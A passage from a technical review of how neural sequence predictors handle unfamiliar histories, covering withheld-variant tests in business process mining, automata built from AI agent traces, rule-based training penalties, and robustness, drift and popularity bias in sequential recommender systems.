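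None of these studies tests its uncertainty estimates on deliberately unfamiliar prefixes, and there seems to be no published test of this kind for business processes. Kunkler and colleagues break their results down by prefix length, but length does not determine how familiar a prefix is. The Sepsis log is the closest to a natural test, since at least 641 of its 1,049 cases follow an order that no other case shares. The 95% intervals for remaining events covered the true value only 80% of the time on this log. But the simpler LSTM reached 93% on the same log, so unfamiliar orders alone do not explain the shortfall.

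A proper test would withhold some variants, or edit prefixes, and check whether the predictions vary more across dropout runs. They might not, because if every run relies on the last activity, all 1,000 will predict D after A-X-C, and the estimate will show almost no uncertainty about a wrong answer.

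## Business records: paths the model never saw

Real logs seldom supply the correct continuation for an unfamiliar path, because nobody has a complete list of the sequences of steps a real process allows. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Process Model Structure?* (Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt, 2022) therefore uses simulated processes with known rules.

### Withholding one variant

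Their test has five steps:

1. Simulate the process until the log contains 100 times as many cases as the process has variants.
2. Remove every case of one variant.
3. Train an LSTM to predict the next activity after each prefix of the remaining cases.
4. Generate as many cases as the original log had, by sampling one activity at a time from the LSTM's predicted probabilities.
5. Count how often the withheld variant appears among them.

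They repeat this until each variant has had its turn. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, compare the number of cases of each variant v in the different logs:

fitness = Σ min(generated(v), training(v)) / all training cases

precision = Σ min(generated(v), original(v)) / all generated cases

generalisation = Σ min(generated(v), withheld(v)) / all withheld cases

Fitness is low if the network generates too few cases of the variants it trained on, and precision is low if it generates variants the process doesn't allow. If the withheld variant had 100 cases and the network generates 80, generalisation is 0.8. Even a perfect copy of the process would score about 0.96 when each variant should appear 100 times, because random sampling makes the counts vary.

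Peeperkorn and colleagues tested four hypotheses: that LSTMs do not properly learn the structure of a process, that measures against overfitting can help, that generalisation gets worse as more variants are withheld, and that it gets worse as more activities run in parallel. Their results supported all but the last.

The researchers used two sets of training settings. They chose the "ordinary" settings the way developers usually do, by picking those that gave the best predictions on a random fifth of the prefixes. These settings included no regularisation, meaning no measures to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. The "regularised" settings added a penalty on large weights and 40% dropout. The researchers chose these because they scored best in trial runs on the first process in the table, with eight of its variants withheld in turn.

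| Process | Variants | Activities the network receives | Case length | Generalisation, ordinary | Generalisation, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five activities in any order | 120 | last 6 | 13 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Seven either-or choices | 128 | last 6 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Eight either-or choices, the first of which fixes the last | 128 | last 18 | 19 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Three choices of one activity, another or both | 64 | last 6 | 15–18 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
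| Two parallel paths, of four and five activities | 126 | last 12 | 24 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Three loops | 27 | last 12 | 16–28 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Fitness and precision were between 0.85 and 0.96 in every case. So with ordinary settings, the networks reproduced the known variants well, but on three of the six processes they hardly ever generated the withheld variant.

Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the differences to the type of process, with parallel activities and the long-range dependency the hardest. The table also fits a simpler explanation. On the three processes with scores near zero, the network received enough of the prefix to identify the whole variant. On the other three, it received only the most recent part, which many variants share, so it could not memorise complete cases. The researchers also gave the networks the whole prefix on eleven randomly generated processes, and one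 result supports this explanation. The process had only sequences and either-or choices, much like the second process in the table, yet it scored 0.08 with ordinary settings.

### Is a missing path forbidden?

Peeperkorn and colleagues call this test lenient because only one variant is missing, but it is harsh in another respect. If the five activities in the first process are labelled P, Q, R, S and T, and the withheld order is P-Q-R-S-T, then all of the roughly 100 training cases that begin with P-Q-R continue with T. To generate the withheld order, the network has to give S a substantial probability after P-Q-R, although S never follows that prefix in training.

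A statistician might defend the memorising network's answer. If all 120 orders were equally likely, the chance of a given one being absent from 12,000 cases would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the log is strong evidence that the company forbids P-Q-R-S-T. The test counts the order as correct because the simulated rules allow it, but a network can reach that answer only by favouring a simple rule ("any order will do") over a well-supported exception. In a real log, most missing variants are missing because they are rare, so their absence is much weaker evidence that they are forbidden. A score of zero in the simulation therefore does not prove that a network would reject a rare but legitimate path in practice.

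### What regularisation changes

Regularisation improved generalisation on every process, with the largest gains where it had been near zero. This is likely because memorising an exception for one exact prefix takes larger or more specialised weights than learning a general rule, so a penalty on weights discourages memorisation.

A network could also score better by spreading its probability more widely, so that the withheld order turns up among many wrong ones. Peeperkorn and colleagues' count of distinct variants, which ignores how often each occurred, gives some sign of this. On the first process, the withheld variant appeared in only 16% of the runs with ordinary settings, but in all runs with regularised ones. Meanwhile, the share of distinct generated variants that the process allows fell from 98% to 59%. On the process with two parallel paths, that share fell from 90% to 25%.

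But each forbidden variant was rare. The figures for the first process imply about 80 forbidden variants in a regularised run, each appearing at most nine times on average. The withheld variant appeared about 84 times. The network had never trained on any of these variants, so it must have learned something about which new orders are legitimate.

Ordinary tuning would not lead a developer to these settings. Stronger regularisation slightly lowered accuracy on the randomly chosen prefixes, because those prefixes came from the same variants as the training data and memorising worked well. The researchers had to score networks on withheld variants to find the regularised settings. A developer could do something similar by setting aside whole variants for tuning, but would then have fewer to train on.

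The eleven random processes showed the same pattern. Generalisation was between 0.07 and 0.34 with ordinary settings and between 0.58 and 0.79 with regularised ones. The share of parallel steps in their design ranged from 0% to 50%, with no visible effect on the scores. However, each level had only one process, and all the processes had between 80 and 160 variants. Parallel steps usually multiply the number of variants, so keeping that number within a narrow range may have removed much of the difficulty.

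### Withholding more variants

Peeperkorn and colleagues next withheld larger groups, up to half of all variants, using the regularised settings on the six processes in the table. Generalisation fell sharply and precision fell slightly. The networks generated some of the withheld variants too rarely and others not at all.

Their earlier workshop paper, *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022), gives figures for a milder version with a slightly different LSTM. When the researchers withheld 20% of the variants instead of one, generalisation fell from 0.92 to 0.89 for the either-or choices, from 0.91 to 0.85 for the long-range dependency and from 0.92 to 0.83 for the loops. These are averages over three random selections, so the smaller differences may be noise.

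All this evidence concerns LSTMs. Peeperkorn and colleagues left Transformers to future work, and it is unclear how they would perform. A Transformer can access every earlier activity directly, which should make it easier to check which of five parallel activities are still outstanding, but also easier to recognise a complete prefix and memorise what followed. Ordinary next-activity training rewards both, so a Transformer might need regularisation as much as an LSTM does.

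### New orders, loops and contexts

Withholding variants tests only unfamiliar orders of activities. Abb and colleagues describe a wider range of scenarios, each with a tiny invented log and a prefix absent from it.

In one log, every case starts with A-B, continues with C1, C2 and C3 in some order, and ends with D-E. The log contains five of the six possible orders and lacks only C1-C3-C2. Swapping the last two activities of the known prefix A-B-C1-C2-C3 gives the new prefix A-B-C1-C3-C2. This edit preserves the answer, because D comes next once all three middle activities are done.

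The count baseline fails here. In the log, C1 and C3 each follow C2 twice and D follows it once, so the baseline predicts C1 or C3, both of which the case has already completed. Abb and colleagues' lookup baseline for real logs gets the original prefix right, but on the new one it falls back on the last activity and makes the same mistake. A predictor that tracks which activities are done would still predict D. It should also handle an edit to the same log that changes the answer. Deleting C2 from the original prefix leaves A-B-C1-C3, so the next activity should be C2.

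The loop scenario is easier. One case runs A-B-C-D, another runs A-B-B-C-D, and the new prefix is A-B-B-B-C. The correct next step is D, but the count baseline also predicts D because D always follows C. A correct prediction therefore does not show that a network has learned that B can repeat.

Other scenarios combine familiar activities with unfamiliar context:

- Different employees have carried out B, and C always comes next. When an employee who has so far done only A carries out B, the answer should still be C.
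- C follows B in cases worth €2 and €499, and D follows B in a case worth €501. If the recorded amount is €2 at A and €499 at B, the answer should be C.
- C followed B in 2022, and D followed it in 2023. A case that started in July 2022 and reached B in May 2023 should continue with D.

Some cases may contain values that are not in the log. Abb and colleagues would expect C for a case worth €200, because C came next for both a lower and a higher amount. For an activity that has never occurred, nothing in the log supports a prediction, and they suggest that a model could answer "unknown".

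Abb and colleagues acknowledge that these expected answers are plausible but not certain. Three cases are too few to establish that the amount matters, let alone where the threshold lies. Some prefixes also have several correct continuations. In one of their logs with parallel activities, H follows G three times and E follows it once. A model that always predicts H after G has the best possible accuracy whether or not it has learned that E is allowed, so a fair test has to look at the probabilities the model assigns. Abb and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity also affects the results of Peeperkorn and colleagues, but the three measures used there avoid most of the problem because they compare the frequencies of sampled cases.

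Ordinary tests contain few such prefixes because their training and test data overlap so much. Abb and colleagues point out that if new cases resemble old ones so closely, a company may not need a predictor that generalises. Whether it does depends on how serious errors on the exceptions would be. An insurer might accept errors on a few unusual letters but would be less willing to accept missed fraud.

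### How an automaton fails

An automaton is a more explicit kind of model, made up of a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues built automata from the logs of AI agents, which are language models that work through tasks by taking actions such as searching files, editing code and running tests. They created one state for each type of action, plus a starting state, and permitted a move from one action to another if the second directly followed the first in the log. They dropped most moves that occurred only once. The state is just the last action, so the automaton has the same information as the count baseline.

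On the insurance log, this method permits the steps A-B, A-X, B-C, X-C, C-D and C-E. Given the unseen prefix A-X-B-C, the automaton rejects the step from X to B, so the user knows that something is unfamiliar. A neural network gives no such warning, because it outputs a probability for every activity after any prefix, and its highest probability may be as large as usual. However, the automaton accepts A-X-C-D, an order that never occurs, because it permits each step individually.

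Cho and colleagues measured the share of steps in an edited log that their automata could still follow. The table gives this share for random edits at an intensity of 10%.

| Agent log | No edits | Substitution | Insertion | Swap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.825 | 0.892 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.999 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.938 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
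| Who&When (failed tasks) | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

Substitution caused the largest average drop, 0.20, against 0.11 for insertion and 0.04 for swaps. The structure of the automaton suggests why. If it cannot follow an inserted action, it can skip that action and continue from the same state. A substitution also removes the original action, so the next step may have no permitted move either. Swapped neighbours often occur in both orders in the log, in which case the automaton can still follow them.

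The automaton can detect an edit even when the drop is small. On both coding logs, it rejected at least one step after every swap tested, but it could usually continue afterwards. Rejections were less frequent after substitutions, at 81% and 87%.

These figures measure whether a sequence is permitted, not how accurately the next action can be predicted. Cho and colleagues also compared the automaton's most common next action with the predictions of small neural networks. On four of the five logs in both comparisons, an LSTM was 8 to 19 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that actions before the last one matter. On the fifth, SWE-smith, the automaton scored 100% and the LSTM 86%. That perfect score is hard to reconcile with the 0.64 bits of uncertainty per step that the paper reports for the automaton on the same log.

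An automaton with such a short memory cannot memorise whole cases, but it would also do badly at generating withheld variants, because it cannot keep track of completed activities. In the process with five activities in any order, after any one of them, each of the other four comes next with probability 1/5, and the process moves on with probability 1/5. Sampling from these probabilities produces a given valid order with probability (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625, instead of the true 1 in 120. Only about 1 in 130 generated cases would contain each activity exactly once.

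Other explicit models can express more. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the Inductive Miner, an algorithm that builds a diagram with dedicated symbols for choices, loops and parallel activities. It reproduced the five-activity process perfectly, even when half the variants were missing. But it could not express the rule that the first choice fixes the last one, so on the process with that rule it generated 256 variants where only 128 are allowed. Its precision and generalisation were both about 0.5, compared with 0.94 and 0.92 for the regularised LSTM. A network may learn almost any rule approximately, including rules that an explicit model cannot capture at all because it has no way to express them.

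### Random errors in the record

Even with the correct diagram, a faulty record can make it hard to tell how far a case has got. In *Efficient Online Computation of Business Process State From Trace Prefixes*, Chapela-Campa and Dumas (2024) simulated 1,000 unfinished cases for each of five processes, then made one, two or three random edits to each prefix. Each edit inserted a random activity, deleted an activity or swapped two neighbouring activities. The edits are answer-preserving because they represent recording errors and leave the case itself unchanged.

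They compared three ways of working out the current state. Token replay moves markers through the diagram and adds a marker whenever the recorded activity would otherwise be impossible. Alignment looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes the prefix fit the diagram. The third method looks up the last few activities in an index. A method succeeds if the state it finds permits the next recorded activity.

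| Method | Sequential process: no edits | One edit | Three edits | Five parallel branches: no edits | One edit | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replay | 100% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 41% | 11% |
| Alignment | 100% | 75% | 44% | 100% | 89% | 71% |
| Index, up to 3 activities | 100% | 82% | 51% | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| Index, up to 10 activities | 100% | 82% | 51% | 100% | 82% | 62% |

Token replay broke down after a single edit because the added markers led to states that the process can never reach. The index did best on the sequential process, where the last activity is enough to identify the state, so errors further back had no effect. With five parallel branches, the state depends on up to ten activities, and looking up three was often not enough even without errors. Alignment used the whole prefix and handled errors better.

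So a short memory protects against old errors in a simple process but loses essential information in a complex one. Chapela-Campa and Dumas did not test neural networks, because a network predicts an activity without identifying a state in the diagram, but the same trade-off should apply to them. The success measure is also easier to satisfy in processes with parallel branches, where many activities are permitted at once and a wrong state may still allow the right activity.

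### Training with rules

If a company knows some of its rules, it can include them in training. Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, write rules in a formal logic of time, for example "whenever a happens, b must happen later", and convert them into an automaton. They then add a penalty to the usual training loss. The global version samples complete endings during training and penalises the network by

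−log(estimated probability that a generated case obeys the rules)

If three sampled cases satisfy the rules with probabilities 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, the average is 0.33 and the penalty is 1.11. At each step, the local version penalises the probability the model gives to activities that would make it impossible for the case to satisfy the rules, so it doesn't need complete endings.

To test this, Mezini and colleagues replaced 10% to 40% of the activity labels in the training data with random ones. At 40%, fewer than 5% of the training cases in the sepsis and travel-permit logs still satisfied all the rules. The table shows the results for Transformers at the 40% level. "Similarity" is based on the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn the predicted ending into the true one.

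| Log | Training | Cases obeying the rules | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Ordinary | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| Sepsis | Global penalty | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| Sepsis | Local penalty | 98.9% | 68.7% |
| BPI 2013 | Ordinary | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| BPI 2013 | Global penalty | 100% | 86.4% |
| BPI 2013 | Local penalty | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| Travel permits | Ordinary | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Travel permits | Global penalty | 98.1% | 85.9% |
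| Travel permits | Local penalty | 99.6% | 85.8% |

With both penalties, the networks' predictions followed the rules far more often. LSTMs improved similarly, from 58.9% to 99.8% on the sepsis log with the global penalty. An ending that follows every rule can still be wrong, and although similarity barely changed in most cases, the global penalty lowered it by five points on BPI 2013, and by nine for the LSTM.

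*DIFF-ERO* (2026) changes the training objective by adding an automaton-based penalty to a Transformer that predicts the next activity. Its evaluation uses a weighted F1 in which common activities count for more, so an improvement on rare paths would barely change the score. *EHHN* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the input by adding events from related objects, such as the invoices and packages that belong to an order. On four public logs, its accuracy was up to 8.1 points higher than that of the strongest alternatives, and its macro-F1 was up to 12.4 points higher. The extra context could settle some cases that the sequence of activities leaves open, but the gains do not show whether the network can handle a new sequence of activities.

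The results of Mezini and colleagues do not answer that question either, because they corrupted familiar cases and withheld no variants. They also took their rules from the test data, using an algorithm to find rules that held in at least 85% of the test cases. They then removed from both the training and the test data every case that broke a rule, which left only about a third of the roughly 7,000 travel permits. A company that knows its rules in advance would not need the test data to find them, but the removed cases may well have included legitimate exceptions.

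This procedure would be harmful on the insurance log. The rule "after a letter, the company must pay" holds in 95% of cases, which is above the threshold, so the filter would delete all 50 investigations. The penalty would then train the network to avoid predicting an investigation after a fraud alert. Accepting only rules that hold in every case would prevent this, but then a single recording error could disqualify a correct rule.

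## Recommendation histories: one changed interaction and a change over time

Shops, streaming services and map apps use sequence predictors to choose what to show a user next. The prefix is the user's past interactions in chronological order, such as films watched or places visited. The predictor ranks every item in the catalogue by how likely the user is to choose it next, and the user sees only the top items, often ten. Researchers call this task sequential recommendation.

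Business processes have dozens of activities, but a catalogue has thousands of items, so even a good recommender usually can't predict the next one with much confidence. There are also no rules that determine the right continuation. After buying a tent, a customer may reasonably buy a stove or a novel. Researchers therefore score a recommender by the rank r it gave to the item that the user actually chose next. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/r. NDCG@10 is the average of 1/log₂(r + 1), with a score of zero if the item is outside the top ten. Neither measure depends on which other items are on the list.

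### Comparing two ranked lists

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, measured how far whole lists move when one interaction in the training data changes. They trained a model M on the original data and a model M′ on the edited data, then computed

RLS = (1 / |X_test|) Σ sim(R_M(x), R_M′(x))

The sum runs over the test interactions x, R(x) is the ranked list a model gives for x, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Despite the name "rank list sensitivity", a high RLS means the lists barely changed.

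One choice for sim is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. Another is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which also depends on the order:

RBO(A, B) = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × |A[1:d] ∩ B[1:d]| / d

Here A[1:d] is the first d items of list A. With p set to the usual 0.9, agreement near the top of the lists counts most. The table compares two invented top-five lists.

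| Depth d | List from M | List from M′ | Items shared so far | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tent | stove | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | stove | tent | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | lamp | lamp | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | boots | rope | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | map | boots | 4 | 0.8 |

The two five-item lists share four of their six distinct items, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.67. RBO is 0.28, but even identical five-item lists would score only 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (Betello, Siciliano and colleagues, 2023) divides RBO by this maximum to get FRBO, which is 0.68 here.

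### One interaction in the training data

Oh and colleagues used four datasets, each with between 134,000 and 1.3 million interactions: music plays on LastFM, visits to places on Foursquare, page edits on Wikipedia and posts on Reddit. They tested an LSTM, two other recurrent networks (JODIE and LatentCross) and TiSASRec, a Transformer-style model that also uses the time between interactions. In each test they deleted, inserted or replaced a single interaction and kept the random seed fixed, so that only the edit could cause a difference.

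They chose the interaction either at random or with a method called CASPER. CASPER links each interaction to the same user's next one and to the next one involving the same item, then counts how many later interactions each one connects to through chains of these links. It edits the interaction with the highest count. An early visit to a busy railway station, for example, might connect to thousands of later visits.

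| Edit (Foursquare, RBO) | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| CASPER deletion | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| CASPER replacement with an unpopular item | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Accuracy hardly changed. In one comparison, a random deletion lowered the LSTM's MRR from 0.8250 to 0.8241. Oh and colleagues give two reasons why the lists can change so much when accuracy barely changes. First, a small change to one training update alters every later update. Second, training rewards the model only for ranking the true next item highly, which leaves the order of the other items poorly determined.

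The size of the effect is hard to judge from these scores. With p at 0.9, two random orderings of 1,000 items would have an RBO of about 0.01, but Oh and colleagues put it at about 0.5, which would make 0.52 almost as bad as random. Random orderings score 0.5 only if every depth counts equally, so the published scores probably depend mostly on items too far down the ranking for any user to see. The Jaccard similarity of the top tens also fell, so the visible lists did change.

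Recommendation lists were less stable for users whose choices the model already predicted poorly. Oh and colleagues compared the 20% of users with the lowest MRR to the 20% with the highest, and the low-MRR group's top-ten lists changed more under every method of choosing the edit. This is probably because many items have nearly equal scores when the model has little information about a user, so a slight change reorders them.

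For almost every user in this test, the edit changes the model but leaves the prefix the same. The test therefore measures how much a recommendation list depends on accidents of training, not whether the model uses a prefix well. To test that, researchers have to keep the model fixed and edit the history they give it at prediction time.

### Edits to every user's sequence

Betello and colleagues also edited training data, but on a much larger scale. They removed between one and ten interactions from the beginning, middle or end of every user's training sequence, retrained the model and tested it on unchanged test data. They used two models common in this field, SASRec (a Transformer) and GRU4Rec (a recurrent network). They trained them on two sets of MovieLens film ratings and on Foursquare visits in New York and Tokyo.

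They also retrained each model on unedited data with a different random seed as a baseline for the edits. The table shows how similar the new top-20 lists were to the originals and how NDCG changed.

| Change | SASRec, MovieLens-1M: FRBO | NDCG | GRU4Rec, New York: FRBO | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 0.549 | 0.5% difference | 0.110 | 0.1% difference |
| Ten removed from the beginning | 0.399 | −0.07% | 0.105 | −0.94% |
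| Ten removed from the middle | 0.385 | −0.73% | 0.110 | −0.44% |
| Ten removed from the end | 0.080 | −56.0% | 0.089 | −7.39% |

For GRU4Rec on the New York data, removing ten early visits from every user's sequence changed the recommendation lists barely more than a new seed did. This casts doubt on the single-edit results too. With a fixed seed, the edit does trigger the change, but once one update differs, the two training runs may diverge much as they would with different seeds. The LSTM's scores fit this explanation because they were almost the same whichever interaction was edited, but LatentCross's scores don't fit it because they depended heavily on which interaction was edited.

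Only removing interactions from the end of a history clearly hurt accuracy. Accuracy fell further on MovieLens as more interactions were removed, but the drop stayed small on Foursquare. Betello and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to Foursquare's longer sequences and larger catalogues.

The earlier study found the opposite pattern for position. In LatentCross, deleting a random user's first interaction lowered RBO to 0.86, while deleting the last lowered it only to 0.96. The two results are compatible because an early edit affects more of the later updates if a model trains on data in time order, while removing the end of every sequence leaves the model without any user's most recent behaviour.

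### Edits at prediction time

*Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) trains models on the original data, then edits each test history, keeping, deleting or inserting items in the ratio 4:3:3. Accuracy fell most for a model trained only to predict the next item.

The test still counts the user's original next choice as correct, so it assumes these heavy edits don't change the right answer. But if the deletions remove all of a user's camping purchases, a tent is no longer an obvious recommendation. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from missing information that no model could recover.

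*Disagreement as Signals* (2026) tested a much lighter edit. It used a language model to pick one item related to a user's history, then inserted that item into the history, dropping the oldest interaction if necessary. A few attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that weight earlier positions, shifted disproportionately and distorted the predictions.

The position of an edit matters here too. Deletion tests in *S2-CAR* (2026) indicate that existing models rely too much on recent interactions and make little use of the middle of a history. The count baseline goes furthest, using only the last item. Relying on recent items may still be right for someone shopping for a single trip.

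*FINEST* (2024) proposes reducing instability by fine-tuning a trained recommender on simulated edits while penalising changes in its rankings. Any recommender trained for stability also needs to be tested with edits that should change its list, such as replacing a run of children's films with horror films.

### A hidden season

Histories also change without anyone editing them, because fashions, seasons and prices change. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that maximum likelihood training fails when an unrecorded context is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the history and the next event.

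In the paper's example, summer leads people to buy both ice cream and beach T-shirts. A model trained on these purchases learns that T-shirts follow ice cream. In winter, someone who buys ice cream probably just likes desserts, so another dessert would be a better recommendation.

Suppose, as an example, that half the training data come from each season and that 80% of ice cream purchases happen in summer.

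| After an ice cream purchase | Probability of a T-shirt | Probability of a dessert |
|---|---|---|
| In summer | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| In winter | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Adjusted for season | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training approaches

P(next | history) = Σ P(next | history, c) × P(c | history)

where c is the context. Ice cream makes summer four times as likely as winter, so the T-shirt scores 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. This is the best prediction as long as the seasons keep their shares in the data, but it fails if the company uses the model only in winter.

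Yang and colleagues aim instead for

P(next | do(history)) = Σ P(next | history, c) × P(c)

The "do" means we treat the history as if someone had assigned it without regard to the season. Each season then gets a weight equal to its overall frequency, here one half, and the dessert comes first.

The adjusted prediction is better in winter and worse in summer, when a T-shirt is the more likely purchase. A model that received the date could be right in both seasons. Ordinary training is also adequate when the history reveals the season, for example by including sunscreen. The argument matters most when the context isn't recorded, the history doesn't make it clear, and the mix of contexts changes after training.

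Since nobody has labelled the contexts, the model has to infer them. Yang and colleagues train it to maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of the adjusted probability:

E[log P(next | history, c)] − KL(Q(c | history) ‖ P(c))

Q is the model's guess about the context, and E is the average over contexts drawn from Q. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises guesses that are far from the overall frequencies P(c). The researchers estimate these frequencies by averaging the model's guesses for randomly generated histories. Their system, CaseQ, has several parallel sub-networks in each layer, and each combination of sub-networks represents one context.

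To simulate the passage of time, they left a gap between the training data and the event to predict. The gap was up to 30 events on MovieLens and up to 20 on Yelp, a business review site. The table gives NDCG@10.

| Data and model | Ordinary, no gap | Ordinary, longest gap | CaseQ, no gap | CaseQ, longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GRU4Rec | 0.436 | 0.371 | 0.448 | 0.406 |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.453 | 0.384 | 0.462 | 0.429 |
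| Yelp, GRU4Rec | 0.428 | 0.395 | 0.440 | 0.426 |
| Yelp, SASRec | 0.436 | 0.402 | 0.452 | 0.433 |

CaseQ roughly halved SASRec's accuracy loss on MovieLens, from 0.069 to 0.033. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because ordinary ensembles as large as CaseQ lost accuracy over longer gaps on two other datasets, much as single models did.

It is less clear that the causal adjustment explains it. When predicting, CaseQ weights its sub-networks by Q(c | history), the context inferred from the history, rather than by P(c), as the adjusted formula requires. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to say what its contexts correspond to in the real world. A gap of 30 events may last an evening for one user and a year for another. MovieLens is also a poor choice for testing change over time, and Oh and colleagues avoided it because people often rate a film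 long after watching it.

### Testing by date

Yang and colleagues' protocol extends leave-one-out testing, which uses each user's last interaction as the test item. Because users stop at different times, the training data can include events that happened after the interaction being predicted. A global temporal split avoids this by training on everything before one date and testing on interactions after it. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes it as the time-based method closest to real use. *Time to Split* (2025) found, however, that a user's first interaction after the split date tends to follow an unusually long pause, so tests that use only this interaction are unrepresentative.

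A simple method can beat neural networks under this stricter test. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) reports that a simple heuristic had the best Recall@10 (the share of cases where the true next item is in the top ten) on five of six datasets. Learned models did better on the sixth, MovieLens-1M. As with the count baseline on business records, a good score on most of these datasets is weak evidence that a model has learned anything complex about histories.

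If the dates of interactions are recorded, the simplest remedy for drift may be to give them to the model. *Beyond Item Order* (2026) adds tokens for the time between interactions. Accuracy generally fell as the time since the user's last interaction grew, but the model with these tokens remained more accurate than the one without them, even after a month or more.

Some datasets drift much more than others. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (Surkov, Osin and colleagues, 2025) reports a staticity index, the average similarity between a person's mix of events in different periods. The index is 0.84 for a set of bank card transactions and 0.36 for Zvuk, a music service. But the bank data have 55 categories and Zvuk has 210,000 artists, so two periods of listening would share few artists even if the listener's taste stayed the same.

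### Popular items

Training pushes recommenders strongly towards the common continuation, because popular items appear after far more training histories than niche ones. The result is usually called popularity bias, but researchers use the term to mean different things. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, distinguish between how popular the recommended items are, how much the recommendations concentrate on a few items, and whether a user's list is more popular than that user's own history. Only the last compares the recommendations with the prefix, so it is the closest to frequent-path bias.

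There is strong evidence that ordinary training concentrates recommendations on a small share of items. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective*, Pembek, Klenitskiy and colleagues (2026) trained GRU4Rec on Yambda, a music dataset. With ordinary training, the top-ten lists for all users together covered only 14.5% of the catalogue. Their alternative objective raised coverage to 73.8% and NDCG@10 from 0.056 to 0.086.

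Their method separates the base rate from the evidence in the history. During training, the score of item i is

z_i + γ log q_i

where q_i is the item's overall popularity and γ sets the strength of the correction. Since the second term already accounts for popularity, the network's own score z_i has to learn only what the history adds. At prediction time, the method drops the popularity term and ranks items by z_i alone. It also uses a sparse loss, which gives implausible items a probability of exactly zero so that training concentrates on the serious alternatives.

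In tests on SASRec with MovieLens-1M, the sparse loss alone raised NDCG@10 by 18% but shifted the recommendations slightly towards popular items. Adding the popularity correction kept the whole gain and made the recommendations much less skewed towards popular items, so that skew had not been improving accuracy. On Zvuk, however, the correction reduced the gain from 6% to 2%, which suggests that favouring popular items was partly justified there by their base rates.

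Schirmer and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. For each user, they took the median popularity of SASRec's top 100 items and measured what share of the user's history was less popular than that median. If the list matched the history, the share would be 50%. It was close to 50% on Foursquare but around 45% on two MovieLens datasets and a set of beer reviews, so those lists were slightly less popular than the histories. Pushing every user's recommendations towards niche items more than doubled the overall mismatch on Foursquare and MovieLens-1M. The top ten items might still be too popular, because a list of 100 has to draw on more of the catalogue.

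A recommender can also default to an individual user's most common category. Surkov and colleagues had models predict a person's next 32 events and scored the mix of categories, ignoring order. On two sets of bank card data and one of retail purchases, a GRU (a recurrent network) that always picked the most likely next event scored about the same as a baseline that repeated the person's most common category 32 times. On a third bank dataset, the GRU did clearly better, scoring 0.477 against the baseline's 0.331.

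| Prediction | Bank cards (MBD) | Bank cards (AlfaBattle) | Retail | Taobao shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common category, 32 times | 0.520 | 0.380 | 0.219 | 0.117 |
| GRU, most likely event each time | 0.528 | 0.375 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| GRU, random sampling | 0.771 | 0.641 | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| Copy of the latest events | 0.830 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.257 |
| Model trained to predict the mix | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.719 | 0.178 |

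Sampling from the GRU's probabilities fixed most of the problem on the first three datasets, as it did for forecasts of remaining events on BPI17, so those probabilities can't have been badly wrong. In their abstract, Surkov and colleagues attribute the collapse into one category to the dominance of common categories, but elsewhere in the paper they report no correlation between the collapse and how skewed the categories are.

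None of these studies measures whether recommendation lists contain more popular items when researchers edit a history or make it unfamiliar. Some shift toward popular items would be justified, because they are the best guess when a history contains no useful information. A simple recommender in *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?* (2026) makes this shift by design. It scores each item by combining counts of how often it followed the items in the history with a weighted term for its popularity. If the history's items have no recorded successors, only the popularity term remains, and every user with such a history gets the same list of popular items.

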